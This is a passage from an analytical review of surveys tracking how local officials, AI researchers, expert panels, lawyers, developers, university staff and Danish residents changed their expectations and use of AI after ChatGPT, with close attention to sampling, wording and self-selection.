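CivicPulse sampled officials at random, which is better than recruiting through a mailing list and a congress app, as the survey of surgeons did. But officials still chose whether to reply. Hatz and colleagues give no response rate, and they acknowledge that those who replied may differ from those who did not. In both years, respondents tended to come from larger, better-educated and more Democratic areas than officials in general. This skew matters less for the comparison between years, unless worried officials became more likely to reply in 2023.

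The percentages in the table are unweighted, so a change in the mix of respondents could have affected them. Republicans made up 54.9% of respondents in 2022 and 59.1% in 2023. Even if every Republican and nobody else had been a pessimist, this change would have raised the share of pessimists by only 4.2 points, far less than the 20 points found. Other characteristics are harder to check. For example, the researchers know the gender of 508 of the 524 respondents in 2022, but of only 358 of the 504 in 2023.

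### Did officials change their minds about particular effects?

Officials also said how they expected AI to affect 17 things between 2025 and 2050, from jobs to the risk of war. Across both survey years combined, 83% expected it to increase surveillance, 69% misinformation, and 62% innovation. Officials were more likely to expect fewer jobs in their community (48%) than more (17%).

Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in any of the 17 expectations between 2022 and 2023, and write that these expectations "do not appear to have shifted". That conclusion seems too strong, because the result depends on how they treated officials who answered "don't know".

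In the main analysis, the researchers counted "don't know" as a neutral answer. For several questions, a fifth or more of officials gave that answer, and counting them as neutral tends to hide changes among those who had an opinion. In a second analysis, the researchers treated "don't know" as missing and estimated what those officials would have answered. Five changes, all pessimistic, then became significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Officials expected worse effects on jobs, quality of life, the US economy and American democracy, and more misinformation. Each shift was between 0.34 and 0.39 points on a five-point scale. These figures describe Democrats, because the statistical model allowed the change to differ by party, but the estimated changes for Republicans were in the same direction.

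The main analysis may also have missed changes because each official saw a random ten of the 17 questions, whereas everyone got the question about 2100. The detailed answers therefore don't contradict the overall swing towards pessimism. They suggest a smaller and less certain change in beliefs about particular effects, perhaps because officials' general feeling about AI changed more than what they expected it to do.

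### More support for regulation, but no more confidence

The survey's strongest evidence of change is the increase in support for regulation. The increase remained significant in a weighted analysis that adjusted for party, age, gender, education and the kind of place each official served (p = 0.003). Among Republicans, support grew from a minority to a majority. It appeared to rise much more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference between the parties was not statistically significant, and Democrats' support had less room to rise because it started at 75%.

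Support did not change significantly for the 15 specific policies in the survey, such as stricter data privacy rules and safety requirements for AI systems in use. Each official saw only five policies, so there were about 170 answers per policy each year, and the survey could easily have missed a change of less than about ten points. Even so, the contrast fits officials who had become convinced that someone should do something about AI but had not decided what.

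The officials did not feel better informed either. In the two years combined, just over half did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI in their position, and 30% did. Hatz and colleagues conclude that the surge of attention to AI had not yet made local officials more confident or better prepared. They did not test this question for change between the years, so a small rise remains possible. As with the surgeons, the officials' expectations changed without a clear improvement in how informed they felt.

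The researchers say they cannot rule out other influences between the two surveys. In March 2023, for example, a widely publicised open letter called for a pause in giant AI experiments. The number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, though some of those came after the second survey. The American public was also becoming more concerned about AI. Much of this was a reaction to generative AI, so it may be part of how ChatGPT affected officials rather than a separate cause. Still, nobody had asked local officials the same questions before 2022, so it is unclear whether they were already becoming more pessimistic.

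### How AI researchers forecast human-level machines

The surveys of AI researchers do allow comparison with an earlier trend, because a similar survey took place in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the two later rounds. In summer 2022 the survey team emailed a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences, and 738 (17%) took part. In October 2023 it emailed everyone it could reach who had recently published at those conferences or four other venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part.

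The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible. The team defined this as when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it.

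The team turned the answers into a single date as follows:

1. Each respondent gave three pairs of a probability and a time. One person might answer that there was a 10% chance within 8 years, a 50% chance within 25 and a 90% chance within 70. (These numbers are invented.)
2. The team fitted a smooth curve to the three points, which gave that person's probability for every year.
3. It averaged the curves of all the respondents.
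4. The 50% date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

A separate, randomly chosen group of respondents answered a similar question, estimating when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The team called this "full automation of labor".

| Combined forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines outperform humans at every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
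| 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance that all occupations are automatable | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Expressing the forecast as a calendar date avoids the problem with the surgeons' "less than five years". A researcher who expected human-level machines in 2050 would have answered 28 years in 2022 and 27 years in 2023, which is the same date. A researcher who always says "thirty years" would have moved from 2052 to 2053. The forecast instead moved earlier, from 2060 to 2047, so at least some of the researchers must have changed their forecasts, unless the two surveys reached people with different views.

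The change was also abrupt. The year by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in about fourteen months. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2023 forecast would still have been about 2060. This is a better estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT than any available for the surgeons, but it rests on only two earlier surveys, which cannot show whether researchers had already begun to shorten their forecasts in the months before ChatGPT.

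The 48-year change for occupations is larger but harder to interpret. The expected date had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, so more than half of the 48-year change reversed that shift, leaving the 2023 date about 22 years earlier than the 2016 one. The samples were also smaller, with 202 usable answers in 2022 and 774 in 2023, though the change was statistically significant (p = 0.005).

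### Were the 2023 respondents different?

The 2023 survey added four venues, which could have brought in researchers with shorter forecasts. To check this, the survey team compared the answers of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those of people who had published only at the new venues. The dates by which the two groups gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task differed by about three months. For occupations, the dates differed by about six years, while the overall forecast had shifted by 48 years. The wider sample therefore explains almost none of the change for tasks and at most a small part for occupations.

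The team also checked whether the people who replied in 2023 were unusual by comparing random samples of respondents and non-respondents, using public information about their careers. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. Most of these characteristics were not significantly associated with forecasts, although people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than others did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that only 7.6% of respondents had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when such machines would arrive, so the survey does not seem to have attracted mainly people with a special interest in that question.

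### How much does the wording matter?

The dates depend heavily on how the team asked for them. The team gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. It gave the other half fixed periods, such as the next 10 or 20 years, and asked for a probability for each. In 2023 the forecast 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year change between the surveys.

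However, the team used both wordings in both years, so wording did not cause the change. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

The difference between tasks and occupations is larger still. In 2023 researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 but to be capable of every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives several possible reasons for the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had considered four jobs and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further away. Some may also have thought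 of physical work only when they read about occupations, or have estimated when employers would adopt the machines instead of when the machines would be capable of the work.

The evidence that AI researchers' forecasts moved earlier is much stronger than the evidence for any particular date, so it would be a mistake to treat 2047 as the year when they believe machines will overtake people.

### Which forecasts moved?

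In both surveys, the researchers also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks. Their dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average change was only one year. ChatGPT thus seems to have changed their view of the distant goal more than of most steps towards it.

If generative AI caused the change, forecasts for writing should have moved more than forecasts for physical work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives some support for this. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the estimated time until AI could write a bestselling novel or story fell by about six years (interval 2.4 to 9.7), while the estimates for folding laundry and driving a truck barely changed. These times are measured from the date of each survey, so about one year of any drop is due to the year that passed between surveys.

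The pattern is not consistent. Estimates also fell by 3.5 years for a two-legged robot that can beat the fastest human runners in a street race, which has little to do with chatbots. The change for writing a good high-school history essay, an obvious task for ChatGPT, was small enough to be due to chance. Researchers may already have expected in 2022 that AI would soon write such essays, which would have left little room for their estimates to fall.

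The respondents' estimate of the time until machines could fully replace AI researchers, their own occupation, fell by about 22 years (interval 9 to 35), the largest change among occupations. Their estimate for surgeons fell by about six years.

### Sooner, but not more dangerous

AI researchers did not become more fearful as they came to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner. Both surveys asked them to assume it would exist and to divide 100% between five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The share who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The average probability they gave it fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%, so the change came mainly from fewer people giving very high probabilities.

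The average probability researchers gave to extreme outcomes, both good and bad, fell slightly, so this was not a general turn to optimism. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Support for giving more priority to AI safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, before ChatGPT, and then hardly changed, reaching 70% in 2023. Someone who compared only 2016 with 2023 could therefore wrongly credit the whole rise to generative AI.

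### Where expert expectations stand in 2026

More recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited more than 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events) and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists. The panel is to run for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

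The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey wave of April and May 2026, which repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

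| Average expected level by 2040, same people both times | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The averages rose only slightly, but some participants changed their forecasts substantially. 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, while 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. The panel began more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show how the release itself affected expectations.

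The same wave covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as a commercially available system that outperforms nearly all professionals at most of their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050, though medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

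The panel's 2050 and the 2047 from the researchers' survey answer questions that went to different groups and used different definitions, so the gap doesn't show that experts moved their forecasts back by three years. The panel also predicted when most of its members would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be later than its arrival. A similar question had already caused confusion in the Forecasting Research Institute's first report. The institute revised it after readers objected that it had presented forecasts of how panel members would vote on a scenario as the probability of the scenario itself.

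In spring 2026 the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before it closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts had done better than superforecasters and the public but had still expected too little progress.

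Some forecasters have since shortened their dates much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November that they all now expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Until then, even the most aggressive forecaster among them had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* the same month that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027. These are small groups who study the subject closely, and the spring panel suggests that their dates are far earlier than those of most experts. No survey yet shows whether AI researchers in general have shortened their dates as much.

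### Why did the two groups move differently?

AI researchers already knew what language models were, so ChatGPT and its successors mainly showed them how fast AI was progressing. Many local officials may have given AI little thought before 2023, and began to hear much more about it just as prominent people were warning of its dangers. That would explain why researchers changed their predicted dates while officials changed their view of the consequences. But neither survey asked people to explain their answers, so this remains a guess.

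The questions differed too. Officials were not asked when machines would outperform people, but like the researchers, they may have come to expect it sooner. If so, some of their pessimism could come from expecting more powerful AI within the century. Researchers judged only the long-run effects of machines that can do everything, and they can be hopeful about those effects while worrying about misinformation in the near term. In 2023, 86% of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a worry similar to the officials'.

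The experts seem more optimistic about AI overall than the officials. In spring 2026, 57.5% of the panel's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2023, only 22% of officials expected a positive effect by 2100. The two groups answered in different years and about different periods, but that probably doesn't fully explain a gap of 35 points.

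## What do surveys of lawyers, teachers, developers and scientists show?

Lawyers, like local officials and AI researchers, changed some of their expectations within about a year of ChatGPT's release. The evidence for lawyers comes from the American Bar Association's (ABA) yearly technology survey, which covered AI both before and after November 2022. The main surveys of software developers and university staff covered AI only after the release, and the publisher Elsevier's survey of scientists has no earlier round with the same questions, so these surveys have no baseline from before ChatGPT. They do show use of AI growing quickly. In some, approval also appears to have fallen as use grew, though part of that fall may come from changes in who answered.

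### Lawyers expected more of AI before they used it more

Few American lawyers reported using AI before ChatGPT, and the share was not growing. In the ABA's 2020 survey, 7% of respondents said their firms used AI tools, down from 8% in 2019, according to Lawyers Mutual's *AI is AWOL in ABA Legal Tech Survey*. The figure rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, according to LawNext's *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025). With 440 respondents in 2023 and 512 in 2024, the margin of error on that 19-point rise is about five points.

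Expectations moved earlier. The table combines the American Bar Association's figures for 2022 and 2023 with those LawNext gives for 2024.

| Share of lawyers who | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought AI was already mainstream in the profession | 6% | 4% | 13% |
| Expected it to become mainstream within three years | 20% | 39% | 45% |
| Named saving time as AI's most important benefit | 25% | 44% | 54% |
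| Were concerned about accuracy | 36% | 58% | 75% |
| Were concerned about reliability | 34% | 48% | 56% |

The share of lawyers expecting AI to become mainstream within three years almost doubled between 2022 and 2023. The three-year window moved forward by only one year in that time. This shift could explain the whole rise only if about 19% of lawyers in 2022 expected AI to become mainstream in the added year, nearly as many as expected it in the three years before that. Some of the rise may instead have come from lawyers who had earlier felt unable to answer. Even so, this is stronger evidence of a change in expectations than the surgeons' forecasts, which were three years apart.

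Use had not clearly grown by then, except among solo practitioners, where it rose from none to 10% between 2022 and 2023. Over the same period, it stayed at 11% in firms with 10 to 49 lawyers and fell from 23% to 16% in firms with 100 or more. Only about 90 lawyers from those large firms answered in 2023, so chance could explain the fall. Many lawyers therefore seem to have changed their expectations because of what they read and heard about generative AI, before their firms had adopted it.

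Lawyers came to expect both more benefits and more problems from AI. The share who named saving time as the main benefit rose each year, and more lawyers worried about accuracy. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who chose saving time rose 19 percentage points, while the share who felt they knew too little about AI to name a benefit fell by only about five. That drop is too small to account for the rise.

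Some of the reported growth in use after 2023 may come from lawyers learning that their firms already used AI. In 2023, 59% did not know whether their firm used or was considering AI, or felt they knew too little about AI to answer. In 2024, that share was 40%, and the 19-point drop is as large as the rise in use. Such learning probably does not explain all of the growth, because use also rose from 26% to 50% among the lawyers who could answer.

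Lawyers had been using AI without recognising it for years. Bloomberg Law's *AI Tech Use Is Common, But Do Lawyers Understand It?* (2020) reported that most respondents to its survey used technology that probably contained AI, but only a third knew this. The ABA's figure of 7% for the same year probably measures the share who knew they were using AI. LawNext also points out that the ABA's 2024 report doesn't define AI, so a lawyer could have answered with document-review software in mind in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2024.

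Other surveys of lawyers give very different results. Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, found that 79% of legal professionals used AI in 2024, up from 19% the year before (LawNext's *AI Adoption by Legal Professionals Jumps from 19% to 79%* (2024)). That is 49 points above the ABA's figure for the same year. Leaving out the ABA's "don't know" answers would close only 20 points of the gap. Clio's "legal professionals" may also be a wider group than the ABA's lawyers in private practice. Firm size also matters. In 2019, when the ABA found 8%, a survey with more large firms found that 20% were using or testing AI (Above the Law's *The Future Is Now* (2019)).

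By 2026 most lawyers surveyed used AI. Among Texas lawyers, use grew from 30% in 2024 to 62% (State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026)). Of the Texas lawyers who chose not to use it, 59% cited ethical concerns, the most common reason. In a Bloomberg Law survey of more than 700 lawyers, 83% used AI at work (Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026)).

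### Software developers: rising use and a doubtful fall in approval

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys developers every year but did not ask whether they used AI tools until 2023. Some developers would already have been using them in 2022, because the coding assistant GitHub Copilot went on sale before ChatGPT came out.

The table draws on Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

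| Share of respondents who | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | Question changed |
| Were favourable to using them | Over 70% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Were unfavourable | Not given | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| Trusted their accuracy | Not given | Not given | 33% | Answers changed |

Stack Overflow asked the same question about use through 2025, so the figures of 44% and 79% are comparable, except that the respondents differed. In 2026 it asked about "AI tools or AI agents" and gave respondents a list of tools to tick. It also stopped asking whether they were professional developers, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains. A list usually prompts people to remember more, and may have done so for American doctors.

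The sharp fall in approval between 2024 and 2025 may partly reflect a change in who answered the question, although Stack Overflow attributes it to novelty giving way to "pragmatic evaluation". In 2024 about 24% of respondents neither used AI tools nor planned to, yet only 6% were unfavourable to using them. If everyone had answered both questions, nearly three-quarters of the people with no plans to use AI would have had to be neutral, unsure or positive about it. The 2024 attitude question probably went mainly to people who used AI or planned to. In 2025 almost as many people answered the attitude question (33,412) as the one about use (33,662), so those answering it must have included most of the people with no plans to use AI.

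A simple calculation shows how much this could matter:

1. In 2025, 16.2% of respondents did not use AI and had no plans to, which leaves 83.8%.
2. Suppose that none of the 16.2% were favourable.
3. The 59.7% who were favourable would then all belong to the other 83.8%, and 59.7 ÷ 83.8 is about 71%.

That is almost the same as the 72% in 2024. The assumption is extreme, but if the 2024 question left out people with no plans, adding them a year later could explain most of the fall.

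Figures for trust are also hard to compare across years. In 2025, 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrusted it. Stack Overflow compared 2025 with 2024 for people learning to code, and the share who trusted AI fell from 49.1% to 37.4%. It notes that it added a neutral answer in 2025, which would have drawn some people away from "somewhat trust". Leaving out learners who had no plans to use AI, as in the calculation above, could raise the share of learners who trusted AI in 2025 to about 46%.

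The 2026 survey then seemed to show a huge recovery. Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% the year before. But it had replaced the answers. Instead of choosing between trust and distrust, respondents picked the statement that best described how they worked:

- 48.0% trusted AI when they could easily verify the output.
- 16.3% trusted it for many tasks, but not for important decisions.
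- 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk tasks.
- 12.3% did not trust it for most tasks.
- 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

The 87% combines every answer except "do not trust" and "not sure". A developer who always checks AI's code might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026, without trusting it any more than before. Counting only the people who trusted AI for many tasks gives 23%, which would suggest a fall from the earlier 33%, but that comparison is no more valid than the one with 87%.

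Approval rose slightly in 2026, from 59.7% to 62.0%. With so many respondents, chance is an unlikely cause. A change in who answered is a more likely cause, because only 47% of the people who took the 2026 survey answered the question about attitudes, compared with 68% in 2025. Developers tired of hearing about AI may have been the first to stop answering. The survey also changed the option "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which may explain why more people chose "very favorable" (31.6%, up from 22.9%).

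A summary in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey results wrongly reports that the share of professional developers who think AI tools struggle with complex tasks dropped to 29%. In the detailed figures, 29% rated the tools good or very good at such tasks, and 41% rated them bad or very poor.

Stack Overflow benefits from AI by licensing its data to improve models, but it loses visitors when chatbots answer programmers' questions. As Waters (2026) pointed out in *Stack Overflow Survey*, the site's most engaged users were more likely to take part because it recruits respondents mainly through its own channels. Developers who have replaced the site with a chatbot are therefore probably underrepresented.

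### University teachers and students

Researchers at Ulster University in Northern Ireland asked staff and students there the same core questions each February from 2024 to 2026. They recruited a new sample each year, though people could take part again. The study therefore works like a repeated cross-sectional survey, although *From Novelty to Normalisation*, by Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (2026), calls it longitudinal. The first survey took place more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

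| Respondents | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 512 | 401 | 401 |
| Doctoral researchers | 56 | 61 | 57 |
| Teaching staff | 68 | 35 | 74 |
| Non-teaching staff | 144 | 102 | 112 |

These add up to 2,023 responses. The paper's stated total of 1,665 leaves out the non-teaching staff. Everyone received a £10 voucher, which probably attracted some people with no special interest in AI.

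Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Between 2024 and 2026, average familiarity with ChatGPT or similar tools rose by 0.49 points among teaching staff and 0.28 among students. Experience of using such tools rose by 0.75 points among staff and 0.39 among students, and by 2026 staff reported more experience than students. Staff also agreed more strongly in 2026 than in 2024 that they built AI into their teaching (up 0.82) and had taken part in training (up 0.88), but their plans to use AI in future did not change significantly.

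Familiarity with the concept of AI rose significantly only among students. Ratings were already high and the staff samples were small, so a modest rise among teachers could have gone undetected. Still, teachers' answers resemble those of the surgeons, who started using chatbots without reporting a better understanding of how AI works.

Trust in AI did not grow with experience. In every year, nearly half of respondents strongly disagreed that they trusted AI to mark assignments, and few agreed. Agreement that text generators could benefit students stayed fairly high and did not change significantly. Students' average rating of AI's value in education fell by 0.28 points between 2025 and 2026, though this could partly reflect different views among the new students who arrive each year as others leave.

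Gerard and colleagues also report that support among students for restricting students' use of AI rose over time, while teachers' support did not change significantly. This contradicts their discussion section, where they describe a widening gap between students and staff, with students becoming less likely to support restrictions and teachers more likely. The average for every group stayed close to neutral.

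### Scientists and clinicians

Elsevier surveyed researchers and clinicians from December 2023 to February 2024 for *The current AI landscape*. Among the 2,999 respondents who had heard of AI, 94% of researchers and 84% of clinicians were familiar with ChatGPT, but only 31% and 19% had used it for work. Google's Bard was the second most familiar product, known to 40% of the two groups combined.

Lack of time explained much of the gap between awareness and use. Of the respondents who had not used AI, 49% had lacked the time to investigate or experiment with it, and 22% had concerns about the tools. Across the whole sample, 36% saw AI as a welcome advancement, 49% had mixed feelings and only 1% saw mostly drawbacks. Researchers were more positive than clinicians (41% against 32%), and men more than women (45% against 27%).

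Elsevier's 2022 report is the closest thing to an earlier measurement. Among the researchers in it who used AI, 66% used it to analyse results, 49% to find defects in large data sets, and only 17% to generate hypotheses. This was specialist software for handling data, so the chatbot users in the later survey were largely doing something new.

Elsevier sells AI tools to researchers and clinicians, so its business benefits from a finding that they welcome AI but lack the time to try it. This is a reason for caution about how Elsevier presents the results, but it isn't evidence that the figures are wrong.

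### How much higher are the figures from volunteers?

The surveys of lawyers, developers and scientists relied on people who chose to respond, and developers could take part only if they came across an invitation. The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey is a useful check because it sampled workers at random. Interviewers questioned about 36,600 workers face to face in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. They asked whether people used AI "that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations" at work, and gave ChatGPT as an example. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) reports that 12% of workers used such AI.

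That is far below the 62% of developers and 30% of lawyers in surveys from the same year, but occupation accounts for much of the difference. Henseke sorted occupations by how many of their jobs consist largely of tasks that LLMs could speed up. AI use was 1.5% in the least exposed fifth, which includes cleaners and kitchen assistants, and nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Computing and legal professionals rank among the most exposed, so they would report high use even in a perfectly representative sample.

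For developers, a closer comparison is American research cited by Henseke, which found that nearly half of workers in computing and mathematical jobs used generative AI in 2024. Stack Overflow's 62% is somewhat higher, as one would expect of a survey that people find through a programming website. For lawyers, the European figures make the ABA's 30% easier to believe than Clio's 79%, although use varied greatly between countries, from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

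Workers in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to use it, but about half of this link came from the kinds of people and organisations found in those occupations. When Henseke compared workers of similar age and sex within each country, those in occupations one standard deviation more exposed were 10.1 percentage points more likely to use AI. The difference fell to 4.9 points after he also accounted for education, computer use, workplace and industry.

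Wording affects results even in random samples. A telephone survey of workers in the European Union in 2024 and 2025 found that 30% had used "AI-powered tools" for work at least once in the past year. The broader term, the twelve-month period and some real growth in use probably explain much of the difference from 12%.

Surveys of whole workforces also found rapid growth, so the trend in the professional surveys cannot be explained only by enthusiasts replying. Henseke notes that the share of UK workers using AI software rose from 15% to 24% between the third quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024. In the United States, use of generative AI at work rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026.

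### Did approval keep up with use?

Use of AI rose among lawyers, developers and university staff. Awareness rose in groups where it was not already high, such as Ulster's staff. Approval did not clearly rise, but the evidence that it fell is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

The steepest reported fall in positive views of AI comes from Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026). Among law firm lawyers who used AI at least three times a week, the share who felt positive about it fell from 73% in 2025 to 51% in the following survey, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026. Among those who used it up to twice a week, the share fell from 38% to 16%. Most of the change was towards neutral rather than hostile views.

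Over the same period, the share of firm lawyers using AI at least three times a week grew from 27% to 47%, so the group of frequent users was no longer the same. Its size has to be part of the comparison:

1. In 2025, positive frequent users made up 27% × 73%, or about 20% of all firm lawyers.
2. In the next survey they made up 47% × 51%, or about 24%.
3. If the original 27% had kept their views, about 21% of the newcomers to frequent use would have had to be positive to produce these figures.

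That is quite plausible, since people who hold back from a technology tend to be less keen on it. If the keenest occasional users became frequent users, approval would also have fallen among the remaining occasional users. Both groups can therefore become less positive without any lawyer changing their mind. Only a panel survey could show whether this happened.

Some of the fall may be real. Lawyers who try AI on harder work discover more of its mistakes, and the ABA found growing concern about accuracy among lawyers generally, which a change in who uses AI cannot explain. Lawyers also worry about the profession as a whole. The share who saw AI's effect on the unauthorised practice of law as a major threat rose from 36% in 2025 to 50% in 2026, according to a Thomson Reuters report cited by NY Daily Record (2026). Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers, so it has little reason to exaggerate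 such fears.

Professionals can find AI useful without feeling positive about it. In the latest Law360 survey, 86% of heavy users at law firms said AI made their work easier, but only 51% of frequent users felt positive about it. Firm lawyers worried most about wrong answers and malpractice claims, followed by the loss of basic legal work that new lawyers learn from.

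## Does using generative AI change a person's mind about AI?

Approval among lawyers who use AI often may have fallen only because less enthusiastic colleagues joined them. To find out whether individuals change their minds, researchers have to question the same people before and after they use generative AI. The few studies that do this suggest that users become less unsure about AI and learn what it is good for. The evidence that using it makes them view AI more favourably is weak, mainly because people who already like AI tend to try it first.

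### A Danish panel from before ChatGPT

Only one of these studies began before ChatGPT's release, and its participants were members of the public, not professionals. In *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare after exposure to ChatGPT*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 5,899 residents of central Denmark, whose average age was 65. In 2022 and again in 2024, participants judged whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. In 2024 they also reported whether they had used ChatGPT. About 20% had, though only 155 used it often.

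Views became more cautious overall. The share who saw more benefit than risk fell from 40.4% to 34.6%, and the share who saw more risk than benefit doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. In the table, "users" are people who had tried ChatGPT by 2024.

| View of AI in healthcare | Users, 2022 | Users, 2024 | Non-users, 2022 | Non-users, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 61.5% | 55.7% | 35.1% | 29.3% |
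| Benefits equal risks | 16.9% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 2.7% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Don't know | 18.9% | 17.2% | 42.7% | 45.1% |

The researchers expected ChatGPT to have the most influence on people who had been unsure. Of the 226 users who answered "don't know" in 2022, 65 (29%) saw more benefit than risk two years later, compared with 272 of 2,010 unsure non-users (14%). That 15-point difference has a margin of error of about six points. At the non-users' rate, about 31 of the users would have switched, so the difference comes from roughly 34 people.

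Isaksen and colleagues then adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes. They also weighted the answers, giving more influence to kinds of people who were underrepresented compared with the region's population. The resulting odds ratios compare users with non-users who had given the same answer in 2022:

- Unsure users had higher odds than unsure non-users of moving to "benefits outweigh risks" instead of staying unsure (3.21, 95% interval 2.34 to 4.40).
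- Users who had seen more benefit than risk had lower odds of becoming unsure (0.32, interval 0.24 to 0.42).
- Users who had thought benefits and risks equal also had lower odds of becoming unsure (0.47, interval 0.32 to 0.69), but were no more likely than non-users to become favourable (1.02, interval 0.70 to 1.48).

The 3.21 does not mean that unsure users were three times as likely to become favourable. Before adjustment they were about twice as likely.

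Some unsure users may have become wary instead. Their odds of moving to "risks outweigh benefits" were higher, but chance could explain the difference in the weighted analysis (odds ratio 1.40, interval 0.84 to 2.32). Without the weights, the odds ratio was 2.35 (interval 1.45 to 3.81). The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may have influenced older unsure people differently from younger ones.

### Who chooses to try ChatGPT?

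Following the same people largely solves the problem of a changed sample, but users and non-users still differ. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, 62% of its future users already saw more benefit than risk in medical AI, compared with 35% of future non-users. Whatever made people favourable to AI may also have led them to try ChatGPT (self-selection).

Comparing people who gave the same answer in 2022 reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose nobody's opinion changes, but people answer partly at random. Future users choose "benefits" 60% of the time and non-users 35% of the time. Among those who answered "don't know" in 2022, 60% of users and 35% of non-users would then choose "benefits" in 2024. It would look as if using ChatGPT had changed people's opinions, even though no opinions had changed. Real answers are less random than this, but unsure people who went on to try ChatGPT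 were probably closer to a favourable view from the start than those who did not.

Comparing the change in each group's total also allows for the different starting points. The unweighted share who saw more benefit than risk fell by 5.8 percentage points among both users and non-users, so these totals do not show that exposure to ChatGPT softened the decline in favourable views, as Isaksen and colleagues conclude. Users who started with a favourable view were more likely to keep it than non-users who did (71% against 52%), but a larger share of users started with one. The groups differed more in uncertainty, which fell by 1.8 points among users and rose by 2.3 among non-users.

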